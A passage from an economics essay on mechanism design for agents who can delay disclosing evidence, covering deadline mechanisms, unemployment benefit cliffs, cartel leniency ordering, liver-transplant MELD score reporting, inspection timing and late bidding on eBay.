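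A mechanism here has two parts. One is the treatment $x_t$, the utility that the manager gets at date $t$ if they haven't disclosed. The other is the reward $R_t$, the constant yearly utility that the manager gets for good after disclosing at $t$. (A varying reward with the same present value would never be better for headquarters, because $F_1$ is concave.) Both sides discount the future at rate $r$. The mechanism is incentive compatible if a manager who knows of the breakthrough never gains by waiting for any length of time $d$,

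$$R_t\ \ge\ r\int_t^{t+d}e^{-r(s-t)}x_s\,ds+e^{-rd}R_{t+d},$$

or by staying silent for good. Because a manager who discloses promptly has shown everything they could ever show, the evidence is normal, and headquarters need only consider mechanisms in which managers disclose at once.

### Why waiting should pay exactly as much as disclosing

Curello and Sinander prove that in any mechanism worth using, the agent is indifferent between disclosing promptly, disclosing late and never disclosing. The reward at each date equals the present value of the treatment that the agent would have had by staying silent:

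$$R_t=r\int_t^\infty e^{-r(s-t)}x_s\,ds.$$

A mechanism is "worth using" here if it is undominated. One mechanism dominates another if it is at least as good for the designer under every probability distribution over arrival dates, and better under some.

In an undominated mechanism, a manager is indifferent between disclosing this year and disclosing next year. If the manager strictly preferred to disclose this year, headquarters could improve the mechanism without giving the manager a reason to wait. If this year's reward is above 0.5, headquarters gains by cutting it a little. Cutting a reward that is already below 0.5 doesn't help, since headquarters itself would prefer to give the manager more. But when this year's reward is 0.5 or less, either this year's treatment of a silent manager or next year's reward must be below 0.5, because otherwise waiting would be at least as good. Headquarters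 then gains by raising whichever is too low.

An indifferent manager might still wait. Headquarters can prevent this at almost no cost by adding the same tiny bonus to every reward, since a manager who waits gets the bonus later. But the manager gains little from having a skilled specialist and so has little reason to train her. Curello and Sinander say their results also hold when the arrival date depends on the agent's hidden effort, but a mechanism of this kind doesn't compensate the agent for that effort.

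### A deadline of five years

When $F_0$ is a straight line up to its peak, as in this example, every undominated mechanism has a deadline. Before the deadline, a silent manager gets a utility of 1, which is what headquarters would choose under the old arrangement. After the deadline, a silent manager gets the lower utility $u^*$ that maximizes the gap between $F_1$ and $F_0$. The gap here is $1+4u-5u^2$, so $u^*$ is 0.4.

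Suppose that the discount rate is 0.1 a year and the deadline is five years. The reward for disclosing at $t$, up to the deadline, is then

$$R_t=\big(1-e^{-0.1(5-t)}\big)\cdot 1+e^{-0.1(5-t)}\cdot 0.4 .$$

| Year of disclosure | Share of the specialist's time the manager keeps | Headquarters' yearly payoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.23 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 2.25 |
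| 4 | 0.46 | 2.24 |
| 5 or later | 0.40 | 2.20 |

A manager who knows of the skill at the start but waits three years to disclose it keeps all the specialist's time for those years and 51% afterward. This is worth 0.64 in present value, the same as disclosing immediately.

The deadline penalizes managers who have nothing to disclose. If the specialist hasn't learned the skill after five years, the manager loses 60% of the specialist's time, and nobody else can use it. A manager who discloses after about three years and two months also keeps less than the 0.5 that headquarters would prefer, so both the manager and headquarters are worse off than they need to be.

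To see why headquarters should concentrate the good treatment at the beginning, consider its total payoff. Let $\tau$ be the date of the breakthrough. Because $F_0$ is a straight line, a plan for treating silent managers is worth the same to headquarters as its average level, and the total simplifies to

$$F_0(R_0)+E\big[e^{-r\tau}\big(F_1(R_\tau)-F_0(R_\tau)\big)\big].$$

The first part depends only on how generous the plan is overall. The second depends on the reward at the moment of the breakthrough, and increases as that reward gets closer to 0.4. Moving good treatment from later years to earlier ones leaves $R_0$ unchanged but lowers all later rewards, because a manager who has already had the good years gives up less by disclosing. A deadline moves as much of the good treatment as possible to the beginning.

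The size of the gain depends on how soon the breakthrough is likely to come. Suppose it arrives at a constant rate, after four and a half years on average. With the five-year deadline, headquarters gets 1.80. If headquarters instead let silent managers keep 64% of the specialist's time forever, the reward for disclosure would also be 0.64 at every date, and headquarters would get 1.69. It would get 1.86 if it could see the breakthrough directly, and 1 if no manager ever disclosed.

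The level after the deadline is 0.4 rather than 0.5 because headquarters also benefits from making silence less attractive. Shifting a little of the manager's treatment from a later year to an earlier one gains headquarters $F_0'$ per unit, since the breakthrough may come first and the later treatment may never be due. The shift also reduces the rewards in between, which loses headquarters $F_1'$ per unit when those rewards are already below 0.5. The gain equals the loss at 0.4, where the two frontiers have the same slope.

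### Choosing the date

Some deadlines are too early whatever headquarters believes about the arrival date. If the reward at the start is below 0.5, all later rewards are too, and a later deadline would bring the rewards closer to what headquarters wants. In the example, this rules out any deadline earlier than 1.8 years.

The best of the later deadlines satisfies $E[F_1'(R_\tau)]=0$, which here means that the average reward at the moment of the breakthrough must be 0.5. Managers who disclose early get more than headquarters would like to give them, and those who disclose late get less. The best deadline is 2.8 years if the average wait for the breakthrough is one year, five years if the average wait is four and a half years, and 7.3 years if it is ten years.

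Agents who tend to learn slowly should therefore have later deadlines, as they would in Dye's model if the designer wanted silence to carry the same weight for slow and fast agents. But the designer has to know which agents are slow. Letting agents choose between the deadlines wouldn't reveal this, because a later deadline raises the reward at every date before it, so all agents would choose the later one.

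### When a gradual decline is better

The frontier is straight if the designer has only two old options and can alternate between them. But the specialist's first few hours with the team are often worth more than the last few. Suppose half of her time gives headquarters three quarters of her full value, so that $F_0(u)=2u-u^2$. Headquarters then loses less by taking away a little of her time for longer than by taking away most of it at once.

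Curello and Sinander show that the treatment of a silent agent should still start at the designer's preferred level and never rise, and that it should approach the level $u^*$ at which the frontiers have equal slopes. The decline may now be gradual. Where it is smooth, its speed is

$$-\dot x_t=h_t\,\frac{F_0'(x_t)-F_1'(R_t)}{-F_0''(x_t)},$$

where $h_t$ is the rate at which breakthroughs arrive among agents who haven't had one yet. The treatment falls faster when a breakthrough is more likely, and more slowly when the old frontier is more curved. Along a straight stretch of the frontier it drops all at once.

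To take one of the cases that they solve exactly, let $F_1(u)=1+4.4u-4u^2$, and let the breakthrough take ten years on average, with a discount rate of 0.1. The best treatment is

$$x_t=0.4+0.6\,e^{-0.1t}.$$

It falls from 1 to 0.76 after five years and 0.62 after ten, while the reward for disclosure falls from 0.70 to 0.58 and then 0.51. Headquarters gets 1.56 under this sliding scale. If there is instead a single drop from 1 to 0.4, the best time for it is after about eight years, and headquarters gets 1.54. A designer who doesn't want to administer a sliding scale therefore loses little here by using a deadline.

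### Cliffs and slopes in unemployment benefits

Unemployed workers usually know of a job offer before the state does, and Curello and Sinander cite evidence that many of them delay starting work. In their model, a worker gets utility $\varphi(C)$ from consumption $C$ and loses $\kappa(L)$ by supplying labour $L$. The state can see whether the worker has a job but not whether they have an offer. It wants to maximise

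$$\varphi(C)-\kappa(L)+m\,(wL-C),$$

where $w$ is the wage and $m$ is the value of an extra unit of public money. A state that could see offers would give everyone the same consumption and make those with offers work. Workers would then be worse off with an offer than without one, which is the conflict of interest in this case.

The gap between the frontiers always narrows as the worker's utility rises, so $u^*$ is zero. Benefits should therefore start at the level $C_0$ at which $\varphi'(C_0)=m$ and fall towards the lowest standard of living that society accepts. *Screening for Breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, describes three countries' schemes as of January 2021. Germany paid 60% of a worker's previous net salary until a deadline and €446 a month after it. France's benefit also dropped sharply at a deadline, to about €510 a month. Italy reduced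 its benefit by 3% a month from the fourth month of unemployment.

A cliff is close to optimal if the worker's utility from consumption is nearly linear, because a sharp drop in income then does little more harm than a gradual one of the same total size. It is also close to optimal if public money matters little to the state. If neither condition holds, Curello and Sinander expect a gradual decline like Italy's to bring substantial gains.

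The second condition supports real cliffs less than it seems to, because as $m$ approaches zero, the extra tax from getting someone into work also becomes worthless to the state. The state could then pay the generous benefit for ever and still come close to the best possible result. Paying it for ever counts as a deadline scheme only because the model allows a deadline that never arrives.

The optimal scheme also rewards workers who start a job early with lower taxes or shorter hours than those who start late. This reward exactly makes up for the benefits they give up. If a state copies the benefit cliff but taxes all workers alike, someone who receives an offer in the second month can still gain by waiting for the benefits to run out.

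Curello and Sinander recommend later deadlines for people who are likely to wait longer for an offer, such as older workers and anyone who loses a job in a recession. France and Germany gave more time to workers over about 50, and both extended everyone's deadline in 2020. This fits the theory, but governments could have done the same out of sympathy for people who were struggling to find work. The earlier version of the model assumes that all jobs are permanent and pay the same wage, that offers stay open indefinitely and that workers can't save. A worker with savings could cope better with a sudden drop in benefits, and one whose offer was about to expire would need less encouragement to take it.

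### What the designer must be able to do

Curello and Sinander point out that the agent doesn't need to prove a claim if the designer can see its own payoff as it goes along. Headquarters could give the specialist a short trial in the other team and quickly discover whether she had the skill. But if results took years to show, a manager with nothing to disclose could get the reward by lying. The reward is worth the same as staying silent, so the tiny bonus that makes prompt disclosure worthwhile would make a false report worthwhile too.

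The agent must also be unable to use the breakthrough in secret. If a manager who kept quiet gained an extra 0.1 a year because the new skill made the specialist more useful to her existing team, every reward would have to rise by 0.1 to make disclosure worthwhile. The reward at the start would then be 0.74 instead of 0.64. The assumption is realistic for unemployed workers in countries where employers report wages to the tax authority, but not for workers who can be paid off the books.

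The most demanding requirement is commitment. At the deadline, headquarters is supposed to take the specialist away for 60% of the time from a manager who probably has nothing to disclose, and leave the specialist idle. Both sides would be better off if headquarters relented. If managers think there is an even chance that it will, silence after the deadline is worth 0.7 to them on average, and the reward for disclosing at the start has to rise to 0.82. Headquarters must also keep its promises to managers who disclose. A manager who disclosed at the start expects to keep 64% of the specialist's time, but headquarters would now prefer 50%. A landlord has the same difficulty with a tenant who has revealed a high value.

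Finally, the designer must face a limit on what it can charge an agent before disclosure. If headquarters could demand any payment for leaving the specialist with her team, its preferred arrangement would leave the manager with no surplus, so the breakthrough could not make the manager worse off.

### Other uses of deadlines

In Curello and Sinander's mechanism, the deadline comes before disclosure, whereas in Bird and Frug's *Dynamic Non-monetary Incentives* (2019), the time limit starts after it. An agent privately comes across investments, which benefit the principal but hurt the agent, and rewards, which do the reverse. The agent can conceal investments, and the principal can forbid rewards. When all rewards are alike, the best way to compensate the agent for an investment is a "carte blanche", a fixed period in which the agent may take every reward that turns up. For instance, a laboratory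 might let a scientist who brings it a useful but tedious project spend the next three months on whatever else they like.

The time limit in Bird and Frug's model exists because rewards are scarce. Curello and Sinander note that with unlimited rewards, the principal could compensate the agent for each disclosure and would always get what it wanted.

Deadlines also help when the designer needs the agent to work as well as to disclose. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) considers a project with several stages in which only the agent sees whether an intermediate stage is complete. The principal guarantees funding until a set date. An agent who reports progress at that date gets a short, fixed period to finish. An agent who doesn't is put on probation, during which the principal cancels the project at random, at a constant rate, until the agent reports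 progress. These reports need no proof, because an agent who falsely claims to be nearly finished will have little time to do a lot of work.

In *Designing Deadlines*, Madsen (2022) considers an expert who knows more than the firm about how much work a project needs and wants to stay employed as long as possible. The best contract has a deadline and incentive payments that decline as it approaches, much as the reward for disclosure falls, and for a similar reason. If the deadline is in month 12, the expert gives up eight months of employment by ending the project in month 4, but only two by ending it in month 10. When the firm can also learn from the project's output, the deadline is strict at first and becomes more flexible as performance declines.

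Random cancellation raises the commitment problem again, since the principal must be willing to cancel the project if the draw selects cancellation. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues find that when setbacks occur late in a project, the sponsor should randomise between cancelling and extending it. A sponsor who can't commit to this gives the contractor more time instead.

### Several agents who know the same secret

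Headquarters needs a deadline to put pressure on the manager because nobody else will reveal the secret. If two people know it, the designer can instead make each fear that the other will disclose it first. Competition authorities do this by offering immunity from prosecution to the first member of a cartel (a group of firms that secretly agree on prices) to confess.

Suppose two firms have broken the law together and each faces a fine of 100. If neither confesses, the authority has a 30% chance of catching both, so each expects to pay 30. If one confesses, its testimony gives the authority an 80% chance of convicting the other. If the authority offers to cut the fine to 45 for any firm that confesses, no matter when, confessing is worse than silence as long as the other firm is silent. Neither firm confesses first, because each can wait and still pay only 45 if the other confesses.

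The authority can do better with the same average discount by charging the first firm to confess 20 and the second 70. If the other firm stays silent, a firm pays 20 by confessing and 30 by staying silent. If the other firm is confessing and each is equally likely to be first, a firm pays 45 on average by confessing and 80 by staying silent. Both firms therefore hurry to confess, and each expects to pay 45, more than if both had stayed silent.

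Landeo and Spier (2020), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, study rules of this kind for groups of wrongdoers. The policy that deters the most gives larger discounts for earlier places in the queue, and everyone in the group reports promptly. They also show that if the harm is not too high, the authority can achieve the ideal level of deterrence at no enforcement cost. In the example, suppose the authority never investigates on its own, charges the first firm nothing and charges the second 70. Silence is never better than confessing, so both confess and pay 35 on average. This is enough to deter any offence whose harm and gain per firm are both below 35, but not more serious ones.

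The best discount for the first firm to confess depends on how much the wrongdoers trust each other. If the authority charges that firm 40 instead of 20, a firm no longer gains by confessing when the other stays silent. Both might then stay silent and expect to pay 30, or both might confess and pay 55. A firm does better to confess if it thinks there is more than a 29% chance that the other will. The smaller discount therefore deters suspicious partners better, but it may not work at all on partners who trust each other.

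*Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) tests this theory in the laboratory. In theory, when there is more than one equilibrium, the best policy depends on which one people are likely to play. In the experiment, participants reported promptly under both a mild and a strong policy, which is encouraging for authorities that don't want to give large discounts. Real cartel members may be harder to set against each other, since they often have cooperated successfully for years and expect to meet again in the same market.

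Evidence from real cartels is hard to interpret because nobody can count the ones that remain hidden. A rise in confessions might mean that the authority is catching more cartels or that there are more to catch. The trend in discoveries over time is more informative. Suppose 20 cartels form each year and last until the authority finds them, and it finds a tenth of those in existence each year. The number of active cartels settles at 200, with 20 discoveries a year. If leniency raises the detection rate to 16%, discoveries jump to 32 in the first year, then fall back to 20 as the stock of old cartels shrinks. They settle below 20 only if fewer cartels are forming.

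Nathan Miller studied two decades of US cartel cases in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). He found that discoveries rose after the US Department of Justice strengthened its leniency programme in 1993, then fell below their earlier level. Miller concluded that the programme had improved detection and deterred new cartels. The early rise is fairly good evidence of better detection, but the later fall is weaker evidence of deterrence because surviving cartels could have become better at hiding. Even when firms race to confess, they may do so late. Members of a cartel that is still profitable have a reason to stay silent, so the race may begin only when the cartel is breaking up or an investigation looks likely.

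A race to confess also favours whoever can move fastest, who may not be the least guilty. Suppose that one of the two firms has a large legal department and would confess first nine times out of ten. If the first to confess is fined 20 and the other 70, the faster firm expects to pay 25 and its partner 65. Without leniency, the faster firm would expect to pay 30, so the policy makes it more willing to break the law, although it still has to find a partner willing to accept the higher expected fine.

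## When and in what order to ask for evidence

US transplant centres report at different speeds too, depending on whether the news helps their patient. Donated livers go mainly to the sickest people on the waiting list. The usual measure is the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which runs from 6 to 40 and uses blood tests to estimate how likely a patient is to die within 90 days. Livers are scarce. Muñoz-Rodriguez (2021), in *Rationing deceased-donor transplants under asymmetric information*, counts about 11,200 new patients and 6,890 transplants a year between 2002 and 2018.

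### Late news of recovery

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the list, requires centres to renew each patient's score every seven days for the sickest group and every month, three months or year for the others. A centre may also file a new score at any time before the deadline. In 2021, Gordon, Katariya and Muñoz-Rodríguez found in the network's records that centres promptly reported changes that raised a patient's priority but tended to hold back changes that lowered it until the end of the permitted period (described in Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026, *When to Request Evidence?*).

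This pattern need not be deliberate. A patient who gets worse is probably having blood tests anyway, while one who is recovering may have none until the next deadline. Some rules also produce the pattern. *Peak-MELD scores, a disease trajectory associated with reduced access to liver transplantation* reports that one German hospital followed a national guideline and recalculated scores at set intervals or "when a higher score became apparent".

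Reporting rises sooner than falls biases the list, whether or not it is deliberate. Suppose patient A's score is always 22, while patient B's is 20 or 24 each week with equal probability. Both must file a result every four weeks, but B's centre tests weekly and files any rise at once. B then appears on the list at 24 in half of all first weeks, three quarters of second weeks, seven eighths of third weeks and fifteen sixteenths of fourth weeks. That averages 77% of weeks, although B's true score is 24 in only 50%, so B ranks above A while being less ill in the other 27%.

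If B's centre tested only at the deadlines, B would appear at 24 half the time, and the errors would go in both directions. B therefore gains from a centre that gets evidence faster. In Dye's model B would lose from this, because a designer who knew that the centre tested every week would infer more from the lack of a new report, whereas the liver list just uses the last score.

Liver transplant candidates' MELD-Na scores change enough that it matters when they are measured. Silberhumer, Györi and colleagues (2023), in *MELD-Na Alterations on the Liver Transplant Waiting List and Their Impact*, analysed 36,806 US patients. The scores of those who died while waiting had worsened by 6.8 points on average. Among those who stayed on the list, the average change was close to zero, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

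Gaming by different centres can cancel out. Until 2002, patients in intensive care had the highest priority for a liver, and some centres put patients there to move them up the list. Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010) found no evidence that patients in areas with several competing centres were sicker at the time of transplant after this rule ended, which suggests that the centres' gaming had cancelled out. Late reporting is less likely to cancel out, because it favours patients whose scores fluctuate over those whose scores are steady.

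A penalty for missing a deadline doesn't fully stop agents from withholding evidence. Under the policy in OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* (2022), a patient whose centre fails to renew a score drops to their previous lower score, and later to 6. Suppose a centre has filed a score of 20 and then one of 30, and the patient has since recovered to 15. If the centre files nothing, the patient drops to 20 instead of 15, and can stay there for the rest of the period allowed for a score of 20. Centres must submit their most recent results with the test dates. This stops them from passing off an old result as new, but somebody still has to notice if a centre leaves out a test.

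Daily updates would remove the problem but place a heavy burden on patients. In *Mitigating Information Asymmetry in Liver Allocation*, Nemati, Icten and colleagues (2020) used clinical data to identify update schedules that are both fairer and less burdensome than the current one.

Muñoz-Rodriguez suggests using patients' histories instead, so that those who admit to being fairly well don't automatically go to the bottom of the list. But rewarding honesty uses up livers. In some versions of the model, the planner does better to stop trying to tell patients apart and hold a lottery.

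### When to ask for another test

Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez reduce the scheduling problem to one patient and two periods. The patient is either urgent or not in each period, and this status persists into the second period with probability $\rho$. At the end of the second period, the authority decides whether to give the patient a liver, and wants to do so only if the patient is urgent then. The patient and the centre act as a single agent who wants the liver whether or not the patient is urgent.

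A test reveals the patient's current condition, at a cost of $c$ to the agent and $k$ to the authority. Without a test, the agent still learns the condition with probability $\pi$, for example because a crisis puts the patient in hospital. The agent can withhold results but not falsify them, and the authority can commit to a rule but can't use payments.

Take $\rho=0.8$, $\pi=0.2$ and a patient who is initially urgent with probability 0.7. The liver is worth 1 to the agent, a correct decision is worth 1 to the authority, and a test costs each of them 0.24.

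An authority that ignored incentives would never ask for a test in the first period, since the patient's condition may change. In the second period, it would ask for one only if it had received no result in the first. An early result of either kind leaves it 80% sure of the patient's current condition. A test would correct the other 20% of decisions, but a fifth of the time the information would have arrived anyway, so the gain is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, which is less than the cost of the test. With no early result, the authority is only 62% sure that the patient is urgent, so the gain is $0.8\times0.38=0.30$, which is more than the cost. If the agent ignores a request, the patient gets no liver.

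Under this schedule, the agent can profit by testing early without being asked. If the result is "urgent", the agent reports it and is certain to get the liver, because the authority asks for nothing more and the agent can hide any later sign of recovery. If the result is "not urgent", the agent keeps quiet, ignores the authority's later request for a test, which would show urgency only one time in five, and hopes for a free result. With this strategy, the agent gets the liver 71% of the time at the cost of one test, for a payoff of 0.472, compared with 0.446 from testing only when asked.

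In general, the deviation pays when both sides' testing costs are in an intermediate range and

$$\frac{c}{1-\pi}<\frac{(1-\rho)\,[\mu_0-(1-\mu_0)(1-\pi)]}{\pi},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the initial probability that the patient is urgent. The right side is 0.46 in the example, and the left side is 0.30.

The best response is to ask for a second-period test after silence and after a report of urgency, but not after a report that the patient isn't urgent. An early report of urgency then no longer secures the liver, so an early test isn't worth paying for. An agent who happens to learn early whether the patient is urgent may as well report it. If the patient is urgent, the request for a test will come anyway, and if not, silence would only bring a request for a test that isn't worth taking.

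| Schedule | Correct decisions | Tests per patient | Authority's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores incentives, with an agent who complies and hides nothing | 97% | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Ignores incentives, with an agent who tests early | 81% | 1.00 | 0.572 |
| Asks again after reports of urgency | 99% | 0.94 | 0.765 |

The authority recovers nearly all of its loss by asking for a few more tests. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez prove that no schedule with fewer requests gets the agent to disclose everything while the authority keeps making the best decision on the evidence it has. Both results are equally informative about the patient's current condition, and the schedule treats them differently only because the agent benefits from one and not the other.

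If evidence never arrived by chance, the authority could prevent early testing more simply by refusing a liver to anyone who filed an early result, since that result would prove that the agent had taken a test without being asked. When $\pi$ is positive, this rule would also punish agents who learned something by accident, and the authority would lose their information.

### What the cost of testing changes

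If a test costs the agent 0.40 instead of 0.24, testing early is no longer worthwhile. The authority can then do slightly better (0.770) by giving the liver to anyone who reports urgency early, without a further test. It must promise to ignore any later evidence of recovery, because otherwise the agent would hide it. If a test costs the authority less than 0.20, the authority prefers to ask again and make fewer mistakes.

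If a test costs each side at most 0.16, the authority can ask everyone for a test in the second period and ignore earlier results, so agents have no reason to test early.

When tests are very expensive for both sides, the authority shouldn't ask for any. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez conclude that it should then give the liver only to patients who volunteer evidence of urgency in the second period. That can't be right for every initial belief. In the example, that rule would be correct 50% of the time, while giving the liver to every patient would be correct 62% of the time.

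Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez suggest shortening the interval before the next update on the real list when a report has raised a patient's priority. The current schedule already does this when a patient moves into a sicker group, but not when the score rises within a group. Their model also applies to many patients competing for a fixed supply of livers, provided that the patients are alike and the rules treat them alike. A more serious limitation is that the authority in the model knows when the liver will arrive and can ask for the test just beforehand. In practice, livers arrive at random, so an authority that wants recent results has to keep asking for them.

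### Frequent reports, late reports and surprise inspections

Asking more often isn't always better, even when reporting is no burden. In *When to ask for an update*, Chen and Oliver (2023) study a project whose value depends on two facts, which an agent may learn one after the other. The agent is biased towards acceptance and can conceal facts but not misrepresent them. It must report either in each period (frequent updating) or only at the end (infrequent updating). The two usually lead to the same outcome if the designer would reject the project without further information, but they can differ if the designer would accept it.

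Suppose a funder is considering a two-stage project. Flaws in the first stage are rare, and the second stage has an independent 50% chance of a flaw. The project is worth 10 to the funder if both stages are sound, −1 if only the first has a flaw, −6 if only the second has one, and −17 if both do. The agent gets 3 more than the funder from any project that goes ahead. The agent can prove a flaw but not the absence of one, so the funder accepts unless it sees a flaw. Under frequent updating, the agent must report a first-stage flaw when it finds one or not at all.

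If an agent finds a flaw in the first stage and knows nothing about the second, it loses 6 on average if the project goes ahead. If it then learns that the second stage is sound, it gains 2 from going ahead, while the funder loses 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent learns about the second stage in time. An agent that hides the first flaw gains 2 with probability $p/2$ and loses 6 on average with probability $1-p$. With the remaining probability of $p/2$, it finds a second flaw and reports that one, which stops the project. The agent therefore hides the first flaw only if $p$ is above $6/7$.

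When $p$ is 0.5, the agent reports the flaw immediately under frequent updating, and the funder loses nothing. Under infrequent updating, the agent waits and hides the flaw if the second stage turns out to be sound, so the funder loses 0.25 on average. When $p$ is 0.9, frequent updating is worse for the funder, who loses 1.35 on average, compared with 0.45 under infrequent updating. Under frequent updating, the agent gambles on good news about the second stage, and one time in ten it learns nothing and can no longer stop a project that neither side wants.

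Chen and Oliver prove the same pattern more generally. The designer does better with frequent updating if the agent is unlikely to learn more later and their interests are close enough, and with infrequent updating if the agent is likely to learn more. They also find that conditional delegation, which leaves the decision to the agent under certain conditions, combines the advantages of both.

Another weakness of a fixed schedule is that the agent knows when nobody will be checking. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a regulator that inspects a firm whose quality depends on hidden effort. The regulator should inspect at regular intervals if it mainly wants information, and at random, at a constant rate, if it mainly wants to motivate the firm.

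A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a factory cares about maintenance only because of the next inspection, and that maintenance done $\tau$ years beforehand counts for $e^{-\tau}$ as much as maintenance done on the day, because equipment wears out and the factory discounts the future. Suppose also that the factory does the work only if it expects this weight to be at least one half. With fixed dates, the factory is most tempted to skip maintenance just after an inspection, so inspections can be at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69, years apart. With random inspections at a constant rate of $m$ a year, the expected weight is $m/(m+1)$ at every moment, so one inspection a year on average is enough.

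The regulator makes almost a third fewer inspections, but its information is older. On average, its last inspection was a year ago, compared with about four months ago under the fixed schedule.

Random requests would therefore do little about late reports on the liver list, since recovery doesn't depend on effort. If updates are due once a month, a patient who recovers keeps the old score for about two weeks on average, compared with a month if requests arrive at random at the same average rate.

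Surprise checks would be more useful against unnecessary treatment. Muñoz-Rodriguez gives the example of starting dialysis without medical need, which raises a MELD score. Heart allocation has a similar problem, because priority depends on how aggressive a patient's treatment is. After the rules for hearts changed in 2018, the odds of a high-priority listing were more than five times what one group of researchers had expected, and changes in the patients didn't explain the difference.

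### Asking applicants in turn

When agents have to pay for their own evidence, the designer can use the order of its requests to make the expense worthwhile. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2023) showed this in *Sequential mechanisms for evidence acquisition*, for a designer with one good that every agent wants. The best mechanism asks agents one at a time and stops when a threshold is reached. Agents whose evidence is expensive, or who look less promising, are asked later or not at all.

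Suppose four applicants want a grant that is worth 1 to each of them. Their values to the funder are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and an applicant can prove its value only by paying 0.3 for a study. If the funder asks all four at once and picks the best, each has a one-in-four chance of winning, which doesn't cover the cost. The funder can ask three at once, since a one-in-three chance is enough, and the winner's value to the funder then averages 0.75.

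The funder does better by asking the four applicants in turn and promising the grant to the first who proves a value of at least 0.7. If nobody does, the best of the four gets it. Anyone the funder asks has at least a 30% chance of winning immediately, so the study is worth its cost. The winner's value averages 0.78, and the applicants pay for about 2.5 studies instead of three.

This only works if the funder keeps its promise to stop. Once an applicant has proved a value of 0.72, the funder would rather hear the next applicant before deciding. If applicants expected that, each would be back to a one-in-four chance and none would pay for a study.

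### When one disclosure changes the next

The order of reports doesn't matter when agents already hold their evidence and the best rule is robustly incentive compatible, but it can matter a great deal when their evidence comes from a common source. Dye and Sridhar (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, analysed firms that tend to receive information at the same time. As with the two applicants who used the same laboratory, one firm's disclosure makes the others' silence more suspicious, so it can prompt several more.

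Suppose two firms have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1. Half the time both can prove their values, and otherwise neither can. Each firm wants its share price to be as high as possible after both have had a chance to report, and investors price each firm at their best estimate of its value.

If the firms report simultaneously, both disclose whatever they have. To see why, suppose both withheld proof of values below some threshold $x$. A firm with a value of exactly $x$ gets $x$ by disclosing. If it stays silent, the other firm discloses with probability $1-x$. Investors then know that the silent firm is hiding something, and price it at $x/2$. If the other firm is silent too, the price is at most one half. Silence is therefore worth at most

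$$(1-x)\,\frac{x}{2}+x\cdot\frac12=x-\frac{x^2}{2},$$

which is less than $x$. The firm would rather disclose, so no threshold above zero can be an equilibrium.

Now suppose firm A reports first, in public. If A discloses, investors know that B has proof, so B has to disclose regardless of its value. If A stays silent, investors reduce their estimate of the chance that B has proof from 50% to 23%, and B withholds values below 0.47. B is therefore less likely to expose A, so A withholds values below 0.29. If A can report again after hearing B, it has even less to lose by waiting. A then stays silent at first with any value below 0.45, and B does the same if A has said nothing.

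A designer who hears such firms one after another therefore misses evidence that simultaneous reports would have provided. Sequential reports worked better for the builder and the client, because the client needed to hear the builder's claim before choosing which photograph to show.

When disclosure is costly, order can matter even if the firms' evidence is independent, because the other firms may have already made the last firm's case by the time it reports. Regulators who want simultaneous reports can set a common filing date, but they also have to stop firms from making announcements before it.

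## Auctions and sales in which buyers hold back

Online auction sites adopted Vickrey's second-price rule, which makes bidding one's true value the best strategy in a sealed-bid auction, but let people bid at any time over several days. On eBay in the late 1990s, a bidder entered a maximum and the site bid on their behalf, keeping the price one small increment above the second-highest maximum. eBay advised users to enter their true maximum early, but many waited until the last few seconds.

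### Late bids and closing rules

Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, compared eBay with Amazon, which then ran auctions under nearly the same rules. eBay auctions closed at a fixed time, while on Amazon any bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without a new bid. The sample covered 480 auctions of computers and antiques, half from each site, with 2,279 bidders.

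| Last bid arrived in the final | eBay (of 240 auctions) | Amazon (of 240 auctions) |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 163 | 54 |
| Ten minutes | 132 | 28 |
| Minute | 89 | 1 |
| Ten seconds | 29 | 0 |

More than half of the eBay auctions got a bid in the last ten minutes, compared with fewer than one in eight on Amazon. More experienced bidders, measured by the number of ratings from trading partners, bid later on eBay but, if anything, earlier on Amazon. These differences suggest that late bidders were responding to the closing rule, not just procrastinating.

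Bidders who wait until the last minute risk missing the auction. Roth and Ockenfels sent questionnaires to 368 people who had bid in the last minute on eBay, and a fifth replied. Most respondents had at some point submitted a bid that arrived after the auction closed, and most had also planned to bid late but been unable to be there. The median estimate was that each problem occurred 10% of the time, so a planned late bid fails about one time in five. Even so, 91% said they had planned from early on to bid late, usually to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down.

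### Why honest early bidding stops being best

In *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions*, Ockenfels and Roth (2006) proved that eBay bidders have no dominant strategy, meaning no strategy that is best against every rival. If your only rival has bid the minimum and will enter an enormous bid once anyone overtakes them, your best strategy is to bid in the last second, when they can't respond. But if your only rival never bids, it is better to bid early, because a late bid might not arrive.

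Real rivals can give a buyer similar reasons to wait. Many people treat eBay like an ordinary auction and raise their maximum a little each time someone outbids them. Suppose a camera is worth 100 to you and 120 to a rival who bids this way and has so far entered a maximum of 20. If you bid 100 early, the rival keeps raising their maximum and wins. If you bid 100 in the last second and your bid arrives in time, you get the camera for about 21. Even with a 20% chance that the bid arrives too late, waiting gains you about 63 on average.

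Late bidding can also be an equilibrium among bidders who fully understand the rules. Suppose an object is worth 100 to each of two bidders and the minimum bid is 10. If both bid 100 early, the price goes to 100 and neither gains anything. If both wait until the last second, each has a 16% chance of being the only one whose bid arrives and paying only 10, for an average gain of 14.4. Neither wants to bid early, because the other would respond at once with a bid of 100. The seller gets 67 on average instead of 100.

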